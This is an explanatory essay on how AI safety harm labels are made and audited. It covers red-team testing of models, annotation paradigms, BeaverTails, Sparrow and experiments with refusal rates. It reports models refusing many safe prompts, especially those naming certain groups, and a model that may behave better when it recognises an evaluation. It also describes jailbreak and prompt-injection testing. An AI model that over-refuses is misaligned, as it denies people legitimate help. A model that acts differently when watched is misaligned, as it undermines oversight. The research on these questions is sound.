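Companies also ask specialists to test models before release. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses what AI models can do with dangerous biology, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the team received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

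The team tested several versions of the same model. Some had all the protections customers would get. Others lacked the system-level classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous biology, so that the testers could see whether the model itself would refuse. One version had neither the classifiers nor the model's own safeguards, which showed what the model was capable of. Ordinary users get only the fully protected version and cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or a classifier.

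SecureBio found that an early version without the classifiers rarely refused a set of requests about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full protections had refused throughout, so the flaw was confined to one layer of defence. Still, a few specialists changed how a major model behaves within about three weeks. A crowdworker's harm label has far less influence because it is one of many thousands.

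The judgment is also different. Someone with the right training has to decide beforehand which questions in a set like this a model should refuse, and counting the refusals is then fairly easy. The specialist's idea of harm shapes the choice of questions, and it concerns people far from the conversation who might fall ill. Rude or distressing wording hardly matters in this kind of test.

In cybersecurity, testers can sometimes check directly whether an attack worked. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, in which Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw would have let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. Astra did not solve any of the fifteen hardest challenges. In OpenAI's own tests with recently disclosed browser flaws, Astra ran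 its own code in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

Such results measure what a model can do, but someone still has to decide which requests it should refuse. OpenAI responded by tightening its default limits on riskier requests. It accepted that this would obstruct some legitimate research into security flaws, and that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. The stricter limits may help owners of vulnerable phones, or may hurt them by preventing a researcher from finding the flaw first, and testing whether an attack works can't settle which.

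Infobae also reports that Astra showed more signs of recognising when someone was evaluating it. This complicates every kind of red-teaming, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than with a customer.

### Names and roles in recent system cards

AI companies describe their tests of a new model in system cards, which name some of the organisations and roles involved, mostly for the severe risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, lists the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research as outside evaluators of alignment, which broadly means whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. The institute also evaluated how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, and another on threat modelling,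 in which experts work out who might cause damage and how, then decide what to test, roughly the reverse of showing a rater two replies and asking which is worse.

OpenAI's mental health testing relies partly on simulated users. The GPT-6 Astra card includes tests in which these users pressure the model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists the same kind of test in October. Simulation avoids exposing a suicidal person to an untested model. But a simulated user can't become more distressed after the conversation or hurt a relative, so someone has to decide from the transcript whether a real person would have come to harm.

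Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, covers everyday misuse as well as weapons and hacking. The new model responded harmlessly to single requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. In longer conversations it improved on biological weapons but did worse on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance. The surveillance result matters particularly for people outside the conversation, because someone whose former partner asks a chatbot for help finding them may never learn that they did.

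The card's summary cites external testing to support its conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research, but doesn't name the testers there. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says its internal policy experts read transcripts of long safety conversations to supplement the numerical results. These experts probably understand the company's rules better than any contractor could, and reading whole conversations lets them notice harm that builds up gradually, but they work for the company that wrote the rules and sells the model. SecureBio and Irregular are separate organisations, but their published work on GPT-6.2 concerns biology and hacking, which doesn't cover a stalker's request or the message to the flatmate's employer.

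To calculate a "harmless response rate" like the one for Opus 5.5, a person or a model has to label each response as harmless or not. If that judge tends to miss polite but damaging replies, the rate will be too high. A comparison between two models is more reliable, provided that the same judge labels both and neither model is better than the other at causing harm politely.

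## Is the label the rater's own judgment or the company's?

A harm label's meaning depends on the question the rater was answering. One rater may find a crude joke harmless but still mark it unsafe because the company's guidelines forbid crude jokes. Another, asked for her personal opinion, may mark the same joke unsafe because it upset her. The two raters appear to agree in the dataset, although only the second gave her own judgment.

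### Giving an opinion or applying a rule

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) called these two ways of labelling text descriptive and prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, so the labels work like a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, they set their views aside and apply a written standard. Which is better depends on the purpose. A scientist studying how opinions about hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, while a social media company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

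Descriptive labels can show how common a view is if the raters resemble the population the researcher is studying, but this takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per text. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that collected labels from 641 people for only 15 texts. Descriptive labels can't show which rater is right, because the method sets no correct answer. When two raters disagree, they may hold different beliefs or one may have misread the text, and the labels don't distinguish the two. A majority vote doesn't help, because it discards the disagreement the researcher set out to measure.

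Prescriptive labels can show whether a text breaks the written rules, as the raters understand them. If raters disagree, either somebody has misapplied the rules or the rules are unclear, so the project can retrain the rater or rewrite the rules. Outsiders can also read the rules and object to them. However, the labels don't show whether the raters or anyone else accepts the rules. Rules also have gaps, which raters fill with their own judgment.

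*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters in prescriptive projects usually don't record which guideline they applied, so later users of the dataset can't tell whether a reply broke the rule on threats or the rule on swearing. The paper proposes that raters report the guideline along with the label. This would be especially useful for harm labels, because the guideline would often show whether the rater was thinking of an absent party.

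Röttger and colleagues also ran an experiment with 60 British workers from Mechanical Turk, in three groups of twenty. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, and the researchers chose posts on which earlier raters had split two to one. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to say whether it met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group, but was told only that hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group or its members.

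| Group | Basis for the label | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group is the most relevant to harm labels. Its raters had a definition to apply, yet they agreed with each other no more than people giving personal opinions did, and there was no systematic difference between the two groups in which posts their raters disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that raters with so little guidance tend to use their own views. If so, a company that gives its raters a sentence or two about harm will mostly collect their opinions, even if it meant to collect something else.

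The detailed guidelines clearly led twenty strangers to label posts consistently, even contentious ones. This shows that people could follow the guidelines, but it doesn't show whether the guidelines described hate speech well.

### What the instructions asked for

In 2022, Anthropic gave its raters no definition of harm, so its labels are mostly descriptive. But a descriptive project needs many opinions on each item, and Anthropic usually collected one. Its labels therefore can't show how opinion divides over a particular reply, and without a written standard nobody can say that a label is mistaken. Röttger and colleagues warn against this kind of middle ground, where a dataset neither records a range of beliefs nor applies one belief consistently. Anthropic wanted to test its training techniques, not to settle what "harmless" means, and loose labels may be good enough for that. They are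 less suitable for anyone who later uses the dataset as a standard of harm.

OpenAI gave the raters who tested InstructGPT a much fuller standard. A harmless output should not cause physical, psychological or social harm to anyone, whether or not they take part in the conversation. It also should not damage property or the environment, or harm institutions that people depend on. Many of the examples were about manners and content, such as showing kindness, avoiding offensive language, and not writing unrequested sexual or violent material. Others were about consequences, including those of bad real-world advice and the promotion of illegal activity.

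The wording was less clear when raters had to choose between outputs that were harmful in different ways. OpenAI told them to ask which was more likely to harm "an end user", and explained in brackets that this meant "the people who will be most impacted by the task in the real world". An end user is normally the person using the product, so a rater who remembers only that phrase will think of the person typing. But the explanation can describe someone else. If a bank employee asks a model to summarise a loan application, the employee is the user, but the applicant has more to lose. Taken literally, the explanation also makes the flatmate an "end user" of the message accusing them of theft.

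Even on the generous reading, this question might not protect the flatmate. It applied only when the outputs were similarly helpful, and these aren't, because the polite accusation does what the user asked and the insulting refusal doesn't. When one output was much more helpful, raters had to prefer it if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task wasn't high-stakes. A rater who took the accusation seriously would still have rejected it. For borderline cases, though, OpenAI's guiding principle was to choose the output the rater would rather receive from an assistant trying to help with the task, which puts the rater in the place of the user, who wants the accusation. OpenAI's definition of harm includes people outside the conversation, but the tie-breaking rules give a rater much less reason to think of them.

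Earlier in the project, OpenAI had asked raters directly whether an output was "potentially harmful". It sensibly dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Raters instead answered narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. But these questions are easiest to answer from the text alone, which doesn't show what the flatmate's employer will do.

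Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, relied much more on rules. They built Sparrow, a chat assistant from the AI company DeepMind that could look up evidence on the web, and wrote 23 rules for it. They based the harm rules on published research about harmful language and the risks of language models, and consulted an in-house legal expert about legal, financial and medical advice. In one task, a rater saw a single rule, such as a ban on threatening statements, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then recorded whether Sparrow had done so. The researchers trained a model to predict these verdicts and used its predictions as part of Sparrow's reward.

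Each of these labels belongs to a known rule, so it avoids the loss that *Let Guidelines Guide You* describes. The rater decides whether a statement is a threat, for example, rather than what harm is. But one rule forbids stereotypes and "any other harmful generalising statements", so the rater still has to decide which generalisations are harmful. Glaese and colleagues report that raters did not always agree about violations.

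Judging one rule at a time also limits what a rater can report. A rater checking for threats would have to mark the courteous message to the flatmate's employer as following the rule, because it threatens nobody. Training would discourage such a message only if another rule covered it, and the researchers acknowledged that their list was incomplete. Raters gave their own opinions in a separate task, where they picked the reply they thought best from several. The researchers kept these preference labels separate from the rule labels, and Sparrow learned from both.

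### How BeaverTails changed its method

For the first two weeks of BeaverTails, annotators decided whether each question and answer was safe and then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, all in one pass. The annotators and researchers disagreed so much about what was harmless that a large part of the ranking data was unusable. Ji and colleagues say the trouble came mainly from deciding how correct an answer has to be to count as harmless and how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control and the legalisation of marijuana.

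The researchers then split the task into two stages. Annotators first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, and marked it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They ranked the answers once the safety labels were in place. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15 per cent.

Most of what Ji and colleagues call improved alignment between researchers and annotators came from the annotators moving towards the researchers' standards. Candidates had to match at least 90 per cent of the researchers' answers on a screening test, and about 70 of roughly 200 did. The labelling firm, AIJet Data, then checked every batch against the researchers' standards. The researchers sampled at least a tenth of the data and accepted a batch only if they agreed with 90 per cent of the labels they checked. They rejected every batch in the first two weeks. Over two months, agreement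 rose from 60–70 per cent to around 90. The annotators' difficulties did change how the researchers organised the task, but the researchers' view of what counted as harm prevailed. The researchers did not require complete agreement, partly because doing so could have brought more of their own biases into the data.

Their written guidelines show how particular that view was. An answer that gave 6 January 2021 as the date of a Ukrainian presidential election counted as safe, because factual errors mattered only when they concerned safety, law or morality. Strong political opinions counted as unsafe, and so did encouraging users to take part in demonstrations, which fell under violence and crime. Many people would consider such encouragement harmless or even admirable, but an annotator who did had to mark it as unsafe or risk having the batch rejected.

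Still, these rules would probably have served the flatmate better than the raters' instincts. Both replies could count as unsafe, the insulting refusal as offensive language and the polite accusation as unethical behaviour, which included deceiving people and spreading rumours. But under the guidelines, the safest answer is often the one that best removes the risk in the question without adding new ones. A rude refusal does this better than a finished accusation, so a careful annotator would have ranked the accusation as more harmful even if the insult was more unpleasant to read.

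Under the new method, annotators agreed with one another on 82 per cent of safety labels but on only 61 per cent of harmlessness rankings. With 45 per cent of the answers marked as safe, chance agreement on safety would be about 51 per cent, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.63. For rankings, chance agreement is about 50 per cent if we ignore ties, so kappa is only about 0.22. The researchers had largely settled which answers count as safe, but not which of two answers is worse, and a harmlessness comparison records only the latter.

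### What makes a label wrong?

The BeaverTails researchers treated a label that differed from their own as a mistake. Coyne (2026) argues that whether this is right depends on the raters' role in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, he distinguishes three possible roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under the extension model, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. A label is wrong if the designers would have chosen differently, and the designers can overrule it for that reason alone.

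On the evidence model, raters tell the designers something they don't know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is dangerous. A label is then wrong if it gets the fact wrong, even if every designer agrees with it. Raters may instead provide evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds an expression offensive. Then one dissenting label is not a mistake, because the dissenter may speak for a real minority, but a group of raters can still mislead the designers if it doesn't resemble the community.

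On the authority model, raters have the right to decide what counts as harmful, and Coyne compares them to a small legislature. A lone crowdworker lacks this right, but a random or representative group of the public might have it if the company agrees to accept the group's decisions. The group's verdict would then count even if the designers thought it mistaken, as long as it was a reasonable view of harm.

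The table applies these models to the flatmate example. Suppose seven in ten raters mark the insulting refusal as more harmful than the polite accusation.

| Model | Useful check on the labels | What the seven-to-three result means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' own answers | The seven are wrong if the designers would have marked the accusation |
| Evidence about facts | Relevant knowledge, and agreement between raters | The seven are wrong if the accusation would do more damage |
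| Evidence about opinion | Whether the raters resemble the community | Most of the community probably finds the insult worse |
| Authority | Whether the raters were a fair sample of the public | The insult counts as worse |

The right answer depends on what would happen to the flatmate only if raters are giving evidence about facts. On the other models, it depends on what the company, the community or the panel thinks. Coyne allows an important exception when designers themselves want the labels to follow the facts about harm. In that case, they should choose raters who are good at judging those facts, not raters who think like the designers.

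### Do developers mix the models?

Coyne argues that developers combine these models in incompatible ways. One result is what he calls self-defeat, where one part of a labelling process undermines another. He places InstructGPT under extension because OpenAI openly said it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. But he objects that OpenAI also tested candidate labellers on recognising sensitive speech and asked which groups' sensitive speech they could identify, which suggests it wanted evidence from them.

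The test is a weak example because OpenAI scored candidates by their agreement with its researchers, as extension requires. The question about groups is better support because OpenAI used it to look for knowledge its researchers may have lacked. But a company could want raters who notice what its researchers would object to if they knew more, which is close to the exception Coyne allows.

He treats Anthropic's labels as evidence, because it chose raters for the sophistication of their conversations and not for agreement with its staff. He objects that researchers discussed hard cases with raters in a Slack channel, which made the raters' judgments less independent, though he accepts that this may have been necessary in practice. The harm depends on what the researchers said, since advice about which reply was worse would matter much more than help with the interface. The small number of raters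 seems a more serious problem for labels meant as evidence, because individual errors cancel out only when many people judge independently.

Vague instructions can cause a related fault, which Coyne calls fragmentation. Some raters guess what the company wants, others give their own opinion, and others think about community standards, so they are answering different questions. He cites OpenAI's instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why raters often disagree. But OpenAI followed that instruction with its long definition of harmless, and all 19 raters who answered its survey agreed that the instructions were clear. The survey isn't conclusive, because more than half the team did not answer and, as Coyne points out, raters may not be able to describe this kind of confusion.

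The hate speech experiment is a better test of his explanation. The control group, which got a brief definition, had a kappa of 0.15, as fragmentation would predict. But the descriptive group knew exactly whose opinion to give and reached only 0.20, so low agreement can't show on its own that raters are confused about their role. The Surge AI contractors who marked replies as unsafe against their own opinion are more direct evidence.

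Coyne worries most about misattribution, where a developer's public account of the labels doesn't match how it produced them. If a company claims to rely on independent raters while steering their answers, it can appear to share the blame for harm that remains its own responsibility. OpenAI largely avoids this problem because it was open about whose preferences it was using. BeaverTails is a more doubtful case. Ji and colleagues present it as a dataset of human preferences and say its annotators tried to judge by universal values, yet those annotators had to agree with the research team about nine times in ten. The paper explains this quality control in full, but people who know the dataset only by its description could easily overestimate how much of the judgment was the annotators' own.

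Some mixtures are sensible. Coyne classes Sparrow under evidence, since whether a reply gives financial advice looks like an objective matter. But the researchers chose the rules, and Coyne counts a company's choice of principles for an AI feedback model as extension. By the same reasoning, Sparrow combines extension with evidence. The two are compatible because the company decides what to forbid and the raters report whether a reply broke the rules.

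Coyne himself calls the cases of self-defeat minor, and his examples support only a modest version of the charge, but his remedy is still useful. He recommends separate labelling procedures for different questions, with raters suited to each. For the flatmate pair, a sample of users could say how offensive the insult is, while people who know about employment could estimate how likely the message is to lose someone a job. Coyne acknowledges that somebody would still have to decide how much each answer should count. A rater who compares the two replies directly makes that decision as part of choosing between them.

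## Do the labels track injury to absent people or offensive content?

When raters choose between an insulting reply and a dangerous one, they don't record why. But a large set of choices can still show which subjects came up, which replies raters preferred and what models learned from them. Anthropic's data is the best to study because the company published it and outside researchers have examined it closely.

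### What the red-teamers asked for

Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers tag 1,000 of the attacks by subject, using up to two of 20 tags for each. Each of the five most common tags can cover both replies that injure someone outside the conversation and replies that mainly offend the reader, as the invented examples in the table show.

| Tag | Reply that could injure an absent party | Reply that would mainly offend |
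|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and injustice | Advice to a landlord on secretly turning away tenants of one race | A racist generalisation that only the user reads |
| Hate speech and offensive language | A post urging neighbours to drive out a family | A list of swear words |
| Violence and incitement | Instructions for drugging someone's drink | A gruesome scene in a story |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying or cheating | The false accusation against the flatmate | A remark that cheating is fine |
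| Bullying and harassment | Abusive messages for the user to send to a colleague | An insult aimed at the user |

Counting tags therefore can't show what the raters cared about. Violence and cheating usually have a victim, but the second tag combines hate speech with offensive language, so a call to attack a minority counts the same as a string of swear words.

Researchers often group injury to absent people with offensive content. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of work on harmful content, sorts it into toxic content, harassment, offensive language and bias. Harassment includes threats to publish someone's private details, but a calm recipe for poison or a believable fraudulent letter doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. The survey uses them only to organise the literature. Used as a definition of harm, they would leave out polite replies that can do serious harm.

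Attacks that sought unethical behaviour succeeded more often than the other four common types, which Ganguli and colleagues suggest may be because they were more subtle. On a map of the whole dataset, requests for advice on committing violence also seemed to succeed more often than attempts to draw out offensive language. So the assistants were apparently better at avoiding offensive language than at refusing to help someone who meant to do wrong. Harm labels can't fully explain this difference, because about 70 per cent of the attacks targeted assistants that had not been trained on any.

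The tags also describe what the red-teamer wanted, which may differ from what the reply would do. In 916 attacks, red-teamers tried to get personal information such as home addresses. The researchers checked some of the results and found made-up addresses. A made-up address looks as bad to a rater as a real one, even though it doesn't expose the person the user is looking for.

### What the raters preferred

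Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) carried out the fullest outside examination in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, auditing Anthropic's public collection of comparisons, which developers had by then used to train more than 200 models. They first used software to group the red-teamers' prompts by meaning, and found ten main topics: racist language, offensive language, sexual content, violence, theft, drugs, privacy, harmful pranks, other illegal activities and a group they called irrelevant.

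The prompts varied in seriousness. Some red-teamers asked how to embezzle money or drug someone at a bar. Others asked for insults about a person's flabby arms, or whether time flows only forward. The dataset has no label for severity, so a comparison about a silly question counts as much as one about a violent crime.

The auditors then read the replies that raters had preferred as less harmful. They developed three categories from 400 conversations and applied them to a random tenth of the 42,000 harmlessness comparisons (about 4,200). The shares below appear to describe that random sample, although the paper doesn't say so explicitly.

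| Category of preferred reply | What it contains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | A refusal on safety grounds, or an explanation of what is wrong with the request | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Nonsense, a repetition of the question, or a failure to understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful | An answer to the harmful request, or a harmful opinion about a minority | 43.7% |

A harmful reply can still be the better of two, so raters did not necessarily get more than two fifths of the comparisons wrong. In one conversation, a user claiming to be a detective asks whom to frame for a murder and suggests a homeless man who is already in jail and has no alibi. One reply proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The other asks whether the user is sure, and whether there are any "homeless friends" to choose from instead. The rater reasonably marked the first as more harmful, but the second would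 only shift the injury to another innocent person. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an illusion of choice, because neither reply was harmless.

This pair is also slight evidence against the idea that raters notice only bad language. Neither reply contains a swear word, and the rater still picked the one that would do more to the man in jail. One example can't show that raters usually think this way, but it shows that the data contains pairs whose wording gives little indication of which reply a rater would pick.

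The unhelpful replies are weaker evidence of raters' reasons. Gibberish injures no one and offends hardly anyone, so a rater who thinks only of victims and one who thinks only of manners would both prefer it to an abusive, dangerous answer. The audit did not include a search for pairs like the flatmate example, which could be used to tell these raters apart.

The audit's percentages are also based on harm labels, which the researchers assigned after reading each conversation only once. They tried not to replace the crowdworkers' idea of harmlessness with their own, and looked mainly at whether the assistant had refused the request. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, the two sets of labels agreed on about 70 per cent of them (kappa = 0.50). Two auditors disagreed over whether it was harmful to reply with a wish that the Black Lives Matter movement were less confrontational.

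The overall shares hardly changed between the two rounds, with 162 conversations marked as harmful in one and 170 in the other. (The published counts add up to 813 labels instead of 800, so at least one is slightly wrong.) Even if a quarter of the replies that the auditors called harmful were actually harmless, about a third of the preferred replies would still be harmful.

More careful selection can produce a cleaner set. The auditors also read 58 harmlessness examples that BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, took from Anthropic's red-team data. They judged 62 per cent acceptable and 12 per cent harmful, though they had expected better from so small a set. A classifier trained on the auditors' labels predicted that 19 per cent of the BeaverTails answers marked as safe were unhelpful. The classifier was right about unhelpful replies only 79 per cent of the time, so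 this is a rough estimate.

### What models learned from the choices

The helpful and harmless parts of Anthropic's dataset cover different topics. Words such as "oregano" and "squash" are typical of the helpful part, while slurs and words about crime are typical of the harmless part. Chehbouni and colleagues counted uses of 50 words for groups of people and found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpful part.

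The imbalance arose because people were asked to provoke an assistant into bigotry, not because any rater decided that the word "Muslim" was harmful. But the word appears mostly in conversations where the preferred reply refuses, fails to understand or is slightly less hateful than the alternative, so a model trained on the data may learn to respond to the word itself.

To test this, the auditors trained three small models, GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They chose older models without extensive safety training so that any caution would come from the new data. They trained one version of each model on only the helpful comparisons, one on the full dataset, and one on a filtered dataset that excluded every conversation whose prompt contained any of the 50 group words. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model from the comparisons without a separate preference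 model.

The auditors tested the resulting models on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which sound dangerous. Each model answered every prompt 25 times. The auditors counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
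| GPT-2 Large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Training on the harm labels clearly led all three models to refuse unsafe requests, which is what Anthropic collected the labels for, but it also led them to refuse many safe ones. The filter removed only about 4 per cent of the training data but cut GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts by nearly a third. It had a smaller effect on OPT and almost none on Pythia. Removing the group words also made all three models refuse fewer unsafe prompts.

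In a second test, which better isolated the effect of each word, the auditors inserted each of the 50 words in turn into the same 25 safe prompts about discrimination. GPT-2, trained on the full dataset, refused 92 per cent of the time when the group was "African American" and 88 per cent when it was "Hispanic", but only 30 per cent for "young" and 20 per cent for "older". Refusing a safe question about African Americans doesn't protect them, and it gives worse service to people who ask about their own community.

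These results measure what the models learned, so they are only indirect evidence of what the raters were thinking. Even perfect ratings could have led to the same unequal refusals, because the red-teamers chose the subjects and small models learn easy patterns. A developer who wants models to respond to injury therefore needs both good raters and ordinary, harmless conversations about the same groups.

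Some of the "refusals" were also just confused replies. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 per cent of replies from the fully trained GPT-2, against 0.1 per cent from the helpful-only version. When the auditors asked how to terminate a contract, the fully trained Pythia replied that it did not understand the question. This is probably because raters had preferred so many unhelpful replies.

On a separate test of toxic language, training on the full dataset reduced GPT-2's chance of producing at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts at a toxic prompt from 54 to 16 per cent. A classifier scored these replies for toxicity, so the result is good evidence that the labels improved the model's language but little evidence about whether it would write the accusation against the flatmate. The three models were small even in 2024, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied to the much larger assistants now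 in use.

Human ratings also depend partly on particular words. *Who and What?* (2026) analysed POPQUORN, a dataset in which people rated how offensive texts were. Negative sentiment and the number of hateful, offensive or vulgar words helped to explain the ratings, but texts with many words about moral or behavioural defects tended to get lower offensiveness ratings. The paper also warns that a moderation system shouldn't react to every text that mentions Muslims or Jews, which is close to what the fully trained GPT-2 did.

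POPQUORN's raters were asked about offence, so offensive words presumably affected their ratings. To find out whether harm labels depend on the same words, researchers would need to show the same replies to two similar groups of raters, asking one group how offensive each reply is and the other how much it could injure someone outside the conversation. Neither *Who and What?* nor the audit did this.

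### Injuries that a rater is likely to miss

Even a rater who thinks carefully about other people needs to know what would hurt them. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that some red-teamers asked for instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine, and that nobody knew whether these workers could judge the answers. Suppose one reply gives a long, confident recipe that could never work, while a short one supplies the step an amateur would get wrong. A rater who doesn't know chemistry will probably mark the long recipe as more harmful, although the short reply is more dangerous.

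The researchers suggested asking specialist organisations to do some of the testing, as AI companies now do for biology and hacking. They also suggested letting crowdworkers flag attacks that require expertise to judge. Flagging is cheap and would help developers who train on the labels, because they could send the flagged answers to a chemist or leave them out.

Red-teamers' lack of expertise also affects which injuries come up in the data. Anthropic trained its models partly on computer code, yet the researchers saw no attacks that asked for malicious programs. They thought more specialists on the red team might have produced some. A preference model gets no direct examples of a danger that no red-teamer asked about, however good the raters are.

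Other injuries take no technical knowledge to recognize but are slow to appear. A friendly reply might encourage someone to move a family's savings into an unsuitable investment. The rater sees a pleasant conversation about money, but the loss may come ten years later and fall partly on a spouse who never saw the conversation.

Some injuries show up only across a large number of replies. For example, an assistant that summarises rental applications for landlords might describe applicants with foreign names a little less warmly. Each summary might be defensible when read alone. Someone who compared thousands of summaries would easily see the pattern, but a rater who sees two replies to one conversation could not.

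The victim may also be missing from the text. The flatmate appears in the user's request, so an attentive rater can picture what happens to them. But a request for fifty glowing restaurant reviews does not mention the rival restaurant or the customers who will waste their money, and a question about getting rid of old engine oil does not mention the people who drink from the river. A rater has to realize these people exist before considering how badly they could be hurt, and a rater paid by the task has little reason to spend time on this.

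A rater with a written rule against fake reviews would not need to imagine the rival restaurant, but no rule will help a rater detect bias that is invisible in a single reply.

### Labelling a request or an exchange

A harm label can apply to a prompt alone or to the prompt together with the reply. A dangerous request injures nobody if the assistant turns it down. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. One model refuses and offers help with the user's own network, and another lists the steps. Both cases would be labelled harmful based on the prompt alone, but the neighbour is at risk only in the second.

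The researchers measured the difference with about 6,000 prompts from four public collections. Each prompt either already had a label or came from a source they treated as benign. Seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families answered every prompt, producing 41,944 usable pairs of prompt and reply. A language model then judged whether each reply complied with a malicious intent.

It marked only 1,535 replies as harmful, or 3.7 per cent, although 53 per cent of the prompts had a malicious label. The prompt labels and the exchange labels agreed on 50.46 per cent of pairs, with a kappa of 0.06. At least 93 per cent of the replies to supposedly malicious prompts were safe.

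Whether a prompt drew a harmful reply depended on the model as well as the prompt. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful reply from at least one of the seven models, 159 from only one, and 18 from all seven. A label attached to a prompt years earlier, perhaps after testing a different model, is therefore a poor guide to how a new model will respond to it.

The prompt labels are useful despite their low agreement with the reply labels. Agreement could not have exceeded about 51 per cent of pairs, because there were far more malicious prompts than harmful replies. The published figures imply that roughly 97 per cent of the harmful replies followed a prompt labelled malicious. The prompt labels therefore missed very few of the harmful exchanges, though they also flagged a great many safe ones.

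The word "malicious" also had two meanings. In AdvBench, which supplied 520 of the 3,178 malicious prompts, it described harmful instructions. The rest came from two collections of prompt injections, which are texts written to make a system ignore its instructions. The task in an injection might be harmless, so part of the mismatch comes from comparing two definitions, as Mishra and colleagues recognise.

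Two people labelled 1,050 of the pairs as a check on the judge. They agreed with each other 92.6 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.66, but one marked 161 replies as harmful and the other only 103. The judge marked 163. The two people applied noticeably different thresholds for harm even though seeing the replies gave them more information.

Classifiers benefited from seeing the reply too. Mishra and colleagues trained five of them on the exchange labels and scored them on a scale where guessing would score about 0.04 and a perfect classifier would score 1. The best, a version of Llama Guard, rose from 0.05 with the prompt alone to 0.89 with the full reply. The other four scored 0.38 to 0.51 with the prompt alone, so a request does contain useful information. About the first third of a reply provided most of the benefit, so a system could stop a harmful answer before finishing it.

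Exchange labels are clearly better for the flatmate example. A prompt label would mark the request as harmful but would not cover the two replies. The judge of an exchange is asked whether the reply complies with a malicious intent, and so would flag the polite accusation but not the insulting refusal. But this test would miss a careless summary that leads to an honest applicant being denied a loan, because nobody in that conversation meant any harm. It could also count a useless bomb recipe as harmful, since the judge does not check whether the recipe would work.

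The same distinction applies to the audit of Anthropic's data, where the ten topics describe prompts and the 43.7 per cent describes replies. The red-teamer who asked the assistant what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup may have hoped it would spell out a slur. If it did, the comparison that followed could have been sensible, even though the prompt looks ridiculous in a collection about harm.

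### Has anyone checked the labels against real damage?

A label on a whole exchange still covers only the conversation, which ends before the flatmate's employer has read anything. A direct check would test whether raters' labels predicted what later happened to the people the replies could have injured.

Safety tests rarely come close to this. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on binary results such as harmful or harmless. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. The researchers object to treating refusal rates and toxicity scores as measures of harm, and point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

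They propose a partial remedy, which is to weight test results by how often people make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

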